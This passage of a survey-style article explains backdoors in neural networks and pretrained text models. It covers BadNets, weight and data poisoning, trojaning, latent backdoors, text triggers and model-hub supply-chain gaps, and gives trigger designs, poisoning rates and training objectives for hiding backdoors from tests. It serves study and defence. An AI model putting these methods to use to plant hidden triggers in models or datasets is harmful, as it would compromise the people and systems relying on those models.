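# Backdoors in pretrained language models: poisoned weights, poisoned word embeddings and the model supply chain since BadNets

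## What a backdoor in a neural network is

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. On every other input, the network works as its users expect. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack with image classifiers, including one that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever it carried a particular sticker. In text, the trigger can be a meaningless string of letters. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020), adding "cf" to a scathing sentence from a film review raised a backdoored model's confidence that the sentence was positive from 0.10% to 100%.

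### Weights, training and checkpoints

A neural network is a function with millions or billions of adjustable values, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by its weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. In a classifier, the last layer produces a probability for every class, and the class with the highest probability is the answer. The network's behaviour comes from all the weights acting together rather than from a line of code such as "if the sticker is present, do this", so even someone who has the whole file of weights cannot tell how the network will behave by reading it.

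Training sets the weights. The trainer needs examples with known answers and a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs lie from those answers. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The trainer shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta),$$

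where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step, and repeats this many thousands of times. Any regularity in the examples that lowers the loss can end up in the weights, including one that the trainer never noticed.

Text models have an extra component at the input, the embedding layer. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding layer is a table with one row, a vector of numbers, for each token. The model looks up only the rows for tokens that occur in the text and computes with those vectors from then on. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that if a model has separate tables for input and output, a training step changes the input row of an absent token only through weight decay, a routine shrinking of weights towards zero. The vector of a rare word can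 therefore stay almost unchanged through a good deal of further training, which makes rare words attractive to attackers.

Developers usually train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model typically learns to predict words in a very large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller dataset for one purpose, such as spotting spam. Pretraining takes more computing power than most organisations have, so practitioners generally download the pretrained weights and do only the fine-tuning themselves. The file they download is called a checkpoint, and it often comes from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face. Practitioners who use a checkpoint did not see the training run that produced it.

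### The two conditions

A backdoored model has to show normal behaviour on clean inputs and the target behaviour, whatever the attacker has chosen, on inputs with the trigger. For a classifier, write $f_\theta(x)$ for the class that the model assigns to input $x$, $y(x)$ for the correct class, $x \oplus \tau$ for the same input with the trigger $\tau$ inserted, and $t$ for the class the attacker wants. Then, for some small $\varepsilon$,

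$$\Pr_{x}\big[f_\theta(x) \neq y(x)\big] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{x:\,y(x)\neq t}\big[f_\theta(x \oplus \tau) \neq t\big] \le \varepsilon .$$

The formula is a special case of a definition in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018), which allows any set of trigger inputs, each with its own wrong label. Gu and colleagues treat the trigger as any yes-or-no property of the input, so it can occur in inputs that no attacker has altered. For example, in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) planted a backdoor that makes a classifier mark every review containing a certain name as positive. Reviewers activate it when they mention the name.

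In practice, a model counts as behaving normally if it is as accurate as a user would expect an honestly trained model to be. Gu and colleagues imagine a user who tests the delivered model on held-out data and rejects it if its accuracy is below a target. The held-out examples do not contain the trigger, so a backdoored model passes, and the test does not show how it behaves when the trigger appears.

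One set of weights can satisfy both conditions because ordinary training can pursue both at once. In the account of Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, the attacker looks for weights

$$\theta_P = \arg\min_\theta \Big[ \sum_{(x,\,y)\in D_c} L_\theta(x, y) \;+ \sum_{(x\oplus\tau,\,t)\in D_p} L_\theta(x\oplus\tau,\, t) \Big].$$

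Here $L_\theta(x, y)$ is the loss on input $x$ with label $y$. The set $D_c$ holds clean examples with their correct labels, and $D_p$ holds examples to which the attacker has added the trigger and assigned the target label. The two sums conflict on clean inputs that already contain the trigger, so the trigger has to be rare. Kurita and colleagues give "the" as an example of a bad choice because it would set off the backdoor in unrelated texts, where users would notice, and later fine-tuning would probably overwrite it.

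In data poisoning, the attacker can only add or alter training examples, so they supply $D_p$ and somebody else minimises the sum. In weight poisoning, the attacker puts the backdoor into the weights before the victim receives them, usually by training the model themselves. Kurita and colleagues studied a harder version, in which the backdoor has to survive the victim's fine-tuning of the poisoned weights.

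### Two measures

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from outside the target class that produce the target behaviour; Kurita and colleagues call it the label flip rate. In the terms of *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), it estimates the probability that a triggered input receives the target label.

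Suppose a test set has 500 positive and 500 negative film reviews, and the attacker's target label is "positive". The backdoored model classifies 915 of the 1,000 unmodified reviews correctly, a clean accuracy of 91.5%, while a model without a backdoor gets 920 right. The tester then inserts the trigger into the 500 negative reviews. The backdoored model labels 490 of them positive, so the attack success rate is 490/500, or 98%. The tester excludes the positive reviews because they would inflate the rate. If they were included, a model with no backdoor that misclassifies 40 reviews of each kind would label 460 + 40 = 500 of the 1,000 reviews positive, and would appear to have an attack success rate of 50%.

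Even with the right denominator, an unpoisoned model's attack success rate is not zero. The model in the example would score 40/500, or 8%, through ordinary mistakes, and Kurita and colleagues measured 4.2% for their unpoisoned sentiment model. A success rate of 10% may therefore be very weak evidence of a backdoor. Cheng and colleagues report that, for models that write text, researchers count how often the output matches or contains an answer fixed in advance, and replace clean accuracy with a quality measure suited to the task.

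### Adversarial examples and other near relations

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. The attacker does not change the model's weights. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in non-malicious models. Anyone can search for a bug, but a backdoor is mainly useful to people who know the trigger. The backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) are the most restricted, because activating them requires a secret key.

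A universal adversarial trigger is harder to distinguish from a backdoor. It is a fixed piece of text that makes an unpoisoned model give the attacker's chosen output on almost any input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found such texts by search. They started with filler such as "the the the", used the gradient to estimate which replacement words would most raise the probability of the wrong answer across a batch of inputs, swapped those in, and repeated. Adding the three words "zoning tapping fiennes" cut a sentiment model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

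SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Putting the single word "nobody" in front of the second sentence made the model label 99.43% of the implications as contradictions. Seven years later, *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) reports a similar result on this dataset, with single words reducing accuracy on the implications from 91% to about 0.1% or less. Finding an effective word took little searching, since "sisters", one of the random words in the paper's baseline, reduced accuracy to 0.6%.

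To someone who sees only inputs and outputs, the word "nobody" is a trigger with a success rate of 99%. A universal adversarial trigger differs from a backdoor in that the attacker takes the weights as given and searches for text that happens to work, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger and changes the weights to suit it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observe that the backdoor attacker therefore needs more access to get the same effect. That access also allows a trigger as small as one pixel, or one that occurs naturally, and a target behaviour more elaborate than a wrong label.

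Security researchers also use the term "data poisoning" for attacks that just make a model worse, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies as availability poisoning. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers added spam full of words from legitimate mail to the training data, and the filters began to flag legitimate mail. Ordinary accuracy tests usually detect this kind of damage, but a backdoor has almost no effect on their results. Malware in a model file is also different from a backdoor, because it is program code that runs on the victim's computer, while a backdoor works through the model's normal arithmetic.

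### Who can plant one

An attacker's options depend on where they stand in the making and distribution of the model.

| Attacker | Can change | Usually cannot change or see |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourced trainer | Training data, labels, training procedure, the weights themselves | The architecture the customer ordered; the customer's held-out test data |
| Data contributor | Some training examples, sometimes without their labels | The training procedure and the weights |
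| Code contributor | The code that computes the loss | The training data and the finished model |
| Publisher of a checkpoint | Everything up to release | The victim's fine-tuning |
| Insider at the developer | Data, code or weights, depending on the job | Whatever colleagues control or review |
| Compromised hub or false mirror | The file that the victim downloads | The developer's original; the victim's fine-tuning |

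An attacker who publishes a backdoored model cannot control what victims do with it afterwards. According to Cheng and colleagues, the attacker typically knows the architecture and the intended task but has neither the victim's data nor their fine-tuning method, and so has to plant the backdoor using substitute data. Distributing the model looks easier. Kurita and colleagues suggest that an attacker could pose as a mirror for a standard set of weights or advertise weights specialised for some field.

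A data contributor has far less access. In what NIST calls a clean-label attack, the contributor does not control the labels, so the attack typically needs more poisoned examples. But *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) cites effective attacks that poisoned only about 100 examples in a web-scale dataset.

In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack, the attacker contributes code used in training but never sees the data or the resulting model. The altered code creates examples containing the trigger during the victim's training. It also balances the main-task and backdoor losses automatically, because the attacker can't tune them by hand. A company that trains its own model on data it trusts is therefore still exposed.

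Most of these attackers must also get the trigger into an input later. They don't need to when the trigger occurs naturally, like the name in a review. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data, which is too strong for these natural triggers.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

Some models without a backdoor also misbehave on particular rare tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "fortawesome" in *GlitchPatch*. A model asked about "fort awesome" correctly described an icon library, but when asked about "fortawesome" it described a game about building forts. Land and Bartolo trace many such glitch tokens to a mismatch between the data used to build the tokenizer and the data used to train the model. A token that is common in the tokenizer's data but nearly absent from the model's gets an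 embedding that training hardly updates. The token "SolidGoldMagikarp" passed their check for under-trained tokens in GPT-2 but failed it in two later models that reused GPT-2's tokenizer with different training data. Land and Bartolo typically confirmed 0.1–1% of a vocabulary as under-trained. Tang and colleagues count 11.86% of the vocabulary as glitch tokens for the current model Qwen3.8-27B, but they use a much broader definition that includes every token the model fails to repeat, spell or count the characters in.

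A glitch token resembles a backdoor trigger because it is rare and the model behaves normally without it, but it has no target behaviour. Nobody chose the faulty output it produces, so there is no target against which to compute a success rate. An odd vector for a rare word in a checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

The watermark of Adi and colleagues, by contrast, is a backdoor. The owner trains a model to give chosen wrong labels to a secret set of inputs, and can later prove ownership of a stolen copy by showing that it gives the same labels. The watermark meets both conditions and is deliberate, and the definition does not require harmful intent. The scheme also requires the hidden behaviour to be hard to remove, which is the property that makes an attacker's backdoor dangerous.

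Spurious correlations are the hardest case to distinguish from backdoors. Wallace and colleagues traced the effectiveness of "nobody" as a trigger on SNLI to the training data, where it had the strongest statistical association with the label "contradiction" of any word in the second sentences. The models had learned this correlation from data that had not been poisoned. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 such weaknesses, at least one in every model. Adding the word "tomatoes" to test reviews flipped one sentiment classifier's prediction on 90% of them. Existing scanners, built to find planted backdoors, detected at most 65 of the 315 weaknesses.

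Tao and colleagues call these natural backdoors because an attacker can exploit them just as well as planted ones. The formula fits this usage, since it describes only the model's behaviour, not how that behaviour arose. Most of the literature reserves the word for deliberate cases, which makes the definition depend on the model's history, and the weights may not preserve any sign of that history. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that even with the training data, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. A user who discovers what "tomatoes" does to a downloaded classifier knows that the classifier is exploitable, but not whether anyone intended it to be.

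## BadNets and the first backdoored image classifiers

In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in classifiers to find out what a user risks by relying on a model that somebody else trained. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) similarly warned in *Neural Trojans* that a vendor of trained networks could hide malicious functions in them. *BadNets* became the standard reference, and researchers who attack text models still use its method as a baseline.

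### Two ways to receive a model

In 2017, training a large image classifier could take weeks on many graphics processors. Gu and colleagues mention that the hourly price of Amazon's 16-processor machine reached its maximum of $144 two days before a major conference deadline that year. Many users therefore paid a cloud service to train their model or started from a published one. Gu and colleagues described an attacker for each case.

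With outsourced training, the customer sends the trainer a dataset and an architecture (the number, type and size of the layers) and gets back the trained weights. As long as the model has the right architecture and passes the customer's accuracy test, the trainer can produce those weights in any way, such as by adding false examples to the data, changing the size of the training steps, or editing the weights directly.

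In the other case, the user adapts a published model to a related task, which is called transfer learning. The adapted model may have different classes from the original. The attacker needs the backdoor to survive the adaptation. The published model must also do well on its original task, or few people will use it, and the adapted model must do well on the new task.

An attacker who could design the network freely could easily build in a backdoor. One part of the network would classify the image, another would detect the trigger, and a final layer would replace the classifier's answer with a wrong one whenever the trigger was present. But a customer who had specified the architecture would notice the extra parts. Gu and colleagues therefore asked whether an ordinary network could perform all three functions if the attacker changed only its weights.

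### Handwritten digits

BadNets starts with MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a standard network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across the image and measures how well each patch matches them, so it responds to local features such as edges. A fully connected layer combines all the numbers it receives. When trained on unpoisoned data, this network classified 99.5% of the digits correctly.

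The trigger was either one bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels there. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner was dark in all the original images, so that no clean image would set off the backdoor. To plant it, they picked training images at random, added copies with the trigger and a false label, and trained the network on the enlarged dataset. In some cases they also had to adjust the training settings, which an outsourced trainer is free to do.

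BadNets tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 combinations of a true digit and a different target digit. The backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and for some combinations it was slightly lower. The attack success rate was lowest, at 99.91%, when the network was meant to read a 1 as a 5.

In a more demanding version, the trigger made the network classify each digit as the next one up, so that a 3 became a 4. The network still had to recognise the digit, because it couldn't give one fixed answer whenever it detected the trigger. Only 0.56% of triggered images failed to produce the intended wrong answer, and the error rate on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network without the backdoor.

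A fixed architecture can hold both a classifier and a trigger detector. Gu and colleagues plotted the filters in the first layer, and some filters appeared to detect only the trigger. The attack worked even when triggered images made up 10% of the training data, and larger shares raised the error rate on clean images. But MNIST is a toy problem, and a bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark is about as easy to detect as a trigger can be.

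### Traffic signs

Road scenes are harder, since signs appear at many sizes and angles. Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of US roads and Faster R-CNN, a network that finds regions of a photograph that may contain an object and then classifies each region. The network had to distinguish stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and pasted digitally onto the lower part of the sign.

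The backdoored networks classified stop signs with these stickers as speed limit signs 90.3% of the time for the square, 94.2% for the bomb and 93.7% for the flower. Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% for the network without a backdoor, and 89.3% (square), 87.1% (bomb) and 90.2% (flower) for the backdoored networks. With the bomb, however, accuracy on ordinary speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which might have made a customer suspicious if they had checked each class separately.

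Gu and colleagues also trained a network to give a random wrong answer whenever a sign had the yellow square on it. It classified 1.3% of these signs correctly, compared with 82.0% for a network without the backdoor.

BadNets also tested the attack on a real stop sign, photographed near the researchers' office with a yellow Post-it note stuck to it. The backdoored network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a network can learn a trigger from digital overlays and then respond to a real object, but one photograph is not enough to estimate how often the attack would work in other light or from other distances.

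This time the researchers found no first-layer filters that specialised in the trigger, probably because the stickers varied in size and angle. They found the detector in the last convolutional layer, where three groups of neurons (individual numbers in the layer's output) became active only when a sticker was present.

### From US signs to Swedish signs

The transfer experiment tested whether a backdoor survives when a victim adapts the model. It went as follows:

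1. The attacker trains a classifier on clean and stickered US signs and publishes it.
2. The victim downloads it and keeps the convolutional layers as they are. This was common advice at the time, because those layers detect general shapes that are useful for many tasks.
3. The victim increases the number of output classes from three to five, to match the Swedish categories, and retrains all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs.
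4. The attacker puts a sticker on a Swedish sign.

Gu and colleagues compared the result with a Swedish classifier that they had made in the same way from an honest US network.

| Swedish classifier | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| From an honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Same, trigger neurons amplified 10 times | 71.3% | 49.7% |
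| Same, amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Same, amplified 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

Without amplification, the backdoored classifier was more accurate than the honestly trained one on clean signs, so the victim had no reason to distrust it. The trigger lowered its accuracy by 13.3 points. It also lowered the honestly trained classifier's accuracy by 2.5 points, because the sticker hides part of the sign. This effect was large on warning signs, where the honestly trained classifier's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 50.8%, so only part of the backdoored classifier's failure on those signs is due to the backdoor.

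In their abstract, Gu and colleagues report an average accuracy drop of 25%, which comes from a stronger version of the attack. Before publishing the US network, the attacker multiplies the weights leading into the trigger neurons, so that these neurons respond more strongly to a sticker. With a factor of 20, accuracy on triggered signs was 45.1%, about 25 points below the honest classifier. Gu and colleagues report a 3% drop in clean accuracy, but the drop is larger in their own figures. The amplified classifier scored 68.3% on clean signs, 4.4 points below the honest one and 6.6 points below the backdoored one without amplification.

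The experiment also shows where the network held the two parts a backdoor needs, a detector for the trigger and a connection from the detector to the wrong answer. The detector was in the convolutional layers, which the victim kept, and Gu and colleagues confirmed that the same groups of neurons became active on Swedish signs with stickers. The connection was in the fully connected layers, which the victim replaced. The new layers were trained only on clean signs, which barely activate the trigger neurons, so they never learned how to treat a strong signal from them. This is probably why the classifier made more mistakes.

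Gu and colleagues counted the attack as a success if accuracy was high on clean signs and low on triggered ones. The attacker did not choose which wrong label a triggered sign received, so there is no target class for which to calculate an attack success rate. This is a much weaker result than making the classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

### The Caffe Model Zoo

An attacker also has to get the backdoored model to a victim. Gu and colleagues examined what was then the most popular source of pretrained image models, the Model Zoo of the deep learning framework Caffe. This forerunner of today's model hubs was a wiki page that listed 39 models. A typical entry linked to a short GitHub page, which linked to the weights on another server and ideally gave a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. If someone has altered the file, a user who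 computes the hash of the downloaded copy will almost certainly get a different result.

Twenty-two of the linked pages listed no hash. The page for Network in Network, a popular model, listed one that didn't match the file users were downloading. The page had 49 stars and 24 comments, but nobody had mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that the model's author had updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash. A malicious change to the weights could go unreported in the same way.

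Caffe did provide a download script that checked the hash. When Gu and colleagues repeated the audit for the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, they found that the script failed for 22 of the 27 models with a GitHub page, so most users were probably downloading the files by hand. The zoo had grown to 44 models, 20 of those 27 pages listed no hash, and no one had yet commented on the Network in Network mismatch. They also tested Keras, another framework, which downloads weights automatically and was supposed to verify them. When they replaced a model's listed hash with zeros, Keras still loaded the model because of a bug in the checking function. They reported the bug to the developers.

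An attacker could edit the wiki to add a model or redirect a link, break into the server that held the weights, or replace the file in transit if the connection was unencrypted. A backdoored model could then spread beyond Caffe, since conversion scripts existed for TensorFlow, Apple's Core ML and several other frameworks.

Hashes protect against only some of these attacks, because an attacker who adds a new model to the wiki can list a valid hash for it. Gu and colleagues therefore recommended that users get models from trusted sources, over channels that prevent tampering, and that repositories require digital signatures, which let a user verify who published a file. Software distributors already had such systems. But a signature cannot show that the publisher is honest. For models from unknown publishers, Gu and colleagues could only call for research on detecting backdoors. One suggestion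 was to inspect the parts of a network that never become active during validation, an idea close to the later defence of pruning unused neurons.

The audit was about the distribution channel. Gu and colleagues did not test whether any of the models in the zoo had a backdoor.

### Poisoning the data alone

The attacker in *BadNets* trains the model. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) considered a much weaker attacker, such as an employee on a data collection team. This attacker can add a few labelled images to the training set but doesn't know the model's architecture and can't see the rest of the data. They attacked a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 images to identify 1,283 people.

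In the simplest attack, the trigger is a single photograph. Chen and colleagues took a photo of one person, made five copies with slight random noise, labelled them as somebody else and added them to the training set. In each of ten trials, the trained model gave the false identity to the original photo and to 20 new noisy copies of it. The attack used only five images out of 600,000, but the backdoor is narrow. The trials show that the model misidentifies one photograph and slightly altered copies of it, not that it would misidentify the same person in a new picture.

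A trigger that works on anyone's face required more images. Chen and colleagues pasted a pair of purple sunglasses onto 57 faces and labeled them all with the target's name. After training, the model identified about 90% of faces with these glasses as the target, while other glasses never set off the backdoor. Its accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained without poisoned data.

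The 57 poisoned images are about 0.01% of the dataset, far below the 10% in the digit experiments. This comparison makes the attack look somewhat harder to detect than it is, because all 57 images carry one person's label. The dataset has fewer than 500 images per person on average, so the poisoned images would make up about a tenth of a typical target's pictures. Someone who looked through that person's photos would have a good chance of noticing the sunglasses.

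Chen and colleagues had an answer to this as well. They blended the trigger $\tau$ into a face $x$ in a chosen proportion,

$$x' = \alpha\,\tau + (1-\alpha)\,x,$$

and used a small $\alpha$ for the poisoned training images and a large one for the attack itself. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the sunglasses are hard for a person to see. The model learned them anyway, and when it later met faces with fully visible sunglasses, the attack success rate was above 90%, again with 57 poisoned images. The choice of trigger mattered a great deal, though. With large black-framed reading glasses, which cover less of the face, the same number of images gave a success rate of 7.25%.

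Real glasses were less reliable. Five people each posed at five angles in sunglasses and again in reading glasses. For each person, Chen and colleagues poisoned the training set with photos of the other four and some digitally edited faces, then tested the model on that person's photos. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for a 100% success rate on two of the five people, but the other three stayed below 100% even with 200. With the reading glasses and 80 poisoned images, the success rate was at least 20%, or one photo in five, for every person. An intruder who can try several poses in front of a camera may need only one of them to work.

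The defences that Chen and colleagues tried did not stop the attack. Counting the images per person did not help because the counts were already very uneven. Discarding the 5% of images furthest from the average image removed none of the poisoned ones. They also tested a victim who started with clean pretrained weights for a face recognition network and retrained only the last layer on the poisoned data. The single-photograph attack still needed only five images, while the sunglasses attack needed 230 to reach 93%. Starting from clean weights therefore made some backdoors harder to plant, but it did not protect a victim whose own data was poisoned.

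### Republishing somebody else's model

*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who has a finished model but no training data. People who download public models are often in this position, because publishers release the weights but not the data. The attacker adds a backdoor and publishes the altered copy. "Trojan" is another word for a backdoored model. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work by A. Geigel from 2013, in which the attacker interferes with the original training. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues pointed out that users had downloaded Mozilla's speech recognition model, DeepSpeech, over 16,000 times in two months, and that there was no mechanism for validating shared models.

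Liu and colleagues tried the obvious approach on a public face recognition network, and it largely failed. They trained the network a little further on images an attacker could find, with a trigger added. When they then put the trigger on faces of people the network had originally been trained to recognize, only 36% were classified as the target. This kind of further training changes the weights too little to override what the network has learned about those people.

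Their solution has three stages. First, the attacker picks the trigger's shape and position, and a neuron inside the network with strong connections to the layer before it. The attacker uses the gradient to find pixel values within the trigger's area that make this neuron as active as possible. In one example, the neuron's value rose from 0 to 107. The attacker thus starts with a trigger that the network already responds to strongly.

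Next, the attacker makes substitute training data. Starting from an average of many faces, they adjust the pixels until the network identifies the image as a particular person with high confidence, and they repeat this for every person the network can identify. The images usually look nothing like the real people, but they work as training data. Finally, the attacker retrains the layers after the chosen neuron on two versions of each image, one with its proper label and one with the trigger and the target's label.

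On the face recognition network, this attack succeeded on 95.5% of faces from the original dataset and 100% of faces from elsewhere, and reduced clean accuracy by 2.6 points to 75.4%. When Liu and colleagues computed a trigger to excite the target's output directly, rather than the internal neuron, the success rate on the original faces was only 18.7%. The attack also worked on networks for recognising speech, estimating age, judging whether a sentence is positive and steering a car in a simulator, where a roadside billboard made the car drive off the track.

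Liu and colleagues ran everything on a laptop. By their own measurements, making the substitute faces alone took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days, although they write that the attack takes less than a day. The other four models took about seven hours or less. All of these attacks took much less time than the weeks or months that the original training of such a network can take.

They also showed that an attacker can make the altered model look better than the original. They included a public benchmark's data when retraining VGG16, an image classifier, and the backdoored version scored 2.7 points higher than the original on that benchmark. The gain came from overfitting, but a user comparing published scores would prefer the backdoored model.

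The attacker has less control over the trigger than in *BadNets*, where they can use any sticker they like. Here they choose only its shape and position, and the network determines the rest. They also can't choose the model's answer once a victim adapts it, although the trigger can still cause errors, as with the Swedish signs. Liu and colleagues turned their backdoored age classifier into a gender classifier by retraining the last two layers. Its accuracy was 76.2% on clean faces and 56.0% on triggered ones, while a model without the backdoor scored 74.8% on faces with the same trigger.

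### Waiting for a class that does not exist yet

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, found a way for an attacker to keep control of a model's output after the victim adapts the model. Their latent backdoor targets a class that the published model doesn't have but the victim is likely to add. For example, an attacker could publish a model that recognises celebrities, with a backdoor aimed at a person who isn't among them. If that person works at a company that later adapts the model to recognise its staff, the model will identify anyone who shows the trigger to the camera as that employee.

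The method attaches the trigger to an internal representation, the list of numbers that some middle layer produces, instead of an output label. The attacker collects some pictures of the target and of other people and temporarily retrains the model with the target as one of its classes. They then compute a trigger pattern that makes other people's pictures resemble the target's at the chosen layer, and adjust the weights to strengthen the resemblance. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, they minimise

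$$L_\theta(x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(h_\theta(x \oplus \tau),\, \phi\big).$$

Here $h_\theta(x \oplus \tau)$ is the chosen layer's output for the image with the trigger, $\phi$ is that layer's typical output for the target, $D$ measures the difference between the two, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that difference relative to the ordinary loss $L_\theta$. Finally, the attacker restores the model's original output layer. The target is no longer among the classes, so nobody can find the backdoor by testing the published model's labels.

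The victim then unknowingly completes the backdoor by keeping the early layers fixed, as the model's instructions recommend, and training the later ones on clean pictures that include the target. Those layers learn to assign the target's label to its internal representation. A picture with the trigger produces nearly the same representation, so it gets the same label.

Yao and colleagues tested this attack on handwritten digits, traffic signs, faces and irises, using at most 50 pictures of the target. The attack success rate was 96.6% for digits and 100% for the other three. In three of the tasks, accuracy on clean inputs was about as good as that of a model without the backdoor, but on faces it was 91.8% instead of 97.4%, a loss that a careful victim could notice. With only one picture of the target, average success rates ranged from 46.6% for digits to 92.4% for faces.

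The attacker has to guess which class the victim will add, but can target several classes at once. In one test, Yao and colleagues imagined an attacker who wants to impersonate a future president and plants a backdoor for each likely candidate. The success rate stayed close to 100% with up to three politicians in one model, and was still 60% with nine.

The attack works only if the victim leaves certain layers unchanged. In the 16-layer face model, Yao and colleagues planted the backdoor at the 14th layer, and the success rate dropped to 0% when the victim retrained any earlier layer. Planting the backdoor much earlier didn't work well with the data and computing power they had, although they thought an attacker with more resources might succeed. Retraining more layers was the only one of the four defences they tried that stopped the attack without ruining the model. However, clean accuracy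 fell as the victim retrained more layers on the same small dataset, and having little data is the usual reason for starting from someone else's model.

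## From image patches to trigger words

An attacker can make an image trigger faint, like the blended sunglasses, or put it in a corner that is irrelevant to the answer. Neither option carries over to text. Words are discrete, as Chen, Salem and colleagues point out in *BadNL* (2020), so an attacker cannot add a small amount to "movie" as they could to a pixel value. They have to insert, delete or replace something, and a reader may notice. The change may also alter the meaning, since one extra letter turns "not" into "knot". And text has no reliably unimportant part like the dark corner of a digit image.

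Length is another difference. A single trigger word makes up 5% of a 20-word sentence but less than 0.5% of a typical film review, where it has to outweigh all the other words. Some researchers compensate by adding more trigger words to longer texts. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) inserted one rare word into film-review sentences averaging 19 words and five into news items averaging 38.

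In large pretrained models, longer text seems to dilute the effect of a trigger word only mildly. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, used one rare word to attack BERT, a pretrained text model that Google released in 2018. The attack success rate was 99.97% on tweets averaging 17 words and 96.33% on film reviews averaging 229 words. The two tasks also differ in subject, so length may not explain the whole gap.

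Most published text triggers are of six kinds:

| Trigger | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | "cf" | Easy to learn; almost never occurs by accident | Looks like an error to readers and filters |
| Ordinary word or name | "first" | Looks normal; users may type it themselves | Clean texts contain it too, which weakens the backdoor or sets it off |
| Fixed sentence | "I watched this 3D movie" | Grammatical if well placed | Parts of the sentence can set off the backdoor |
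| Combination of words | "friends", "cinema" and "weekend" in one text | The attacker can write any sentence around the words | Needs extra training examples; may not survive fine-tuning |
| Sentence structure | A "when" clause, a comma, then the main clause | No added word to find | Needs many poisoned examples; rewriting can change the meaning |
| Writing style | Biblical English | No fixed word or structure to find | Lowers clean accuracy; rewriting can change the meaning |

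### A trigger sentence in film reviews

*A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019) reported one of the first backdoor attacks designed for text. An LSTM is a network that reads a text word by word and updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory. The final layers of the attacked classifier used this memory to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

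The attacker in this experiment is a data contributor who knows nothing about the model. Dai and Chen took 10,000 training reviews, inserted a trigger sentence into 50 to 500 of the negative ones and relabelled these as positive. They put the sentence at a random point in each review, sometimes in the middle of another sentence, so that the model would learn to respond to it anywhere and the attacker could later place it wherever it read naturally. Dai and Chen tried three trigger sentences, from the five-word "I watched this 3D movie" to a 15-word version that added the company, the cinema and the day.

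| Trigger sentence | 0.5% of data poisoned | 1% | 2% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 57.5% | 82.0% | 96.8% | 99.3% |
| 10 words | 72.6% | 90.3% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| 15 words | 78.4% | 95.5% | 98.3% | 99.7% |

The figures are attack success rates, averaged over five runs. Longer sentences raised the success rate when there were few poisoned reviews, which fits the idea of dilution, but length made little difference above a 2% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy stayed between 83.5% and 84.4%, against 84.5% for a model trained on clean data. Dai and Chen did not measure how often that clean model labelled triggered negative reviews as positive. Given its accuracy, it probably did so about 15% of the time, so the lowest success rates in the table partly reflect ordinary mistakes.

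### Characters, words and sentences

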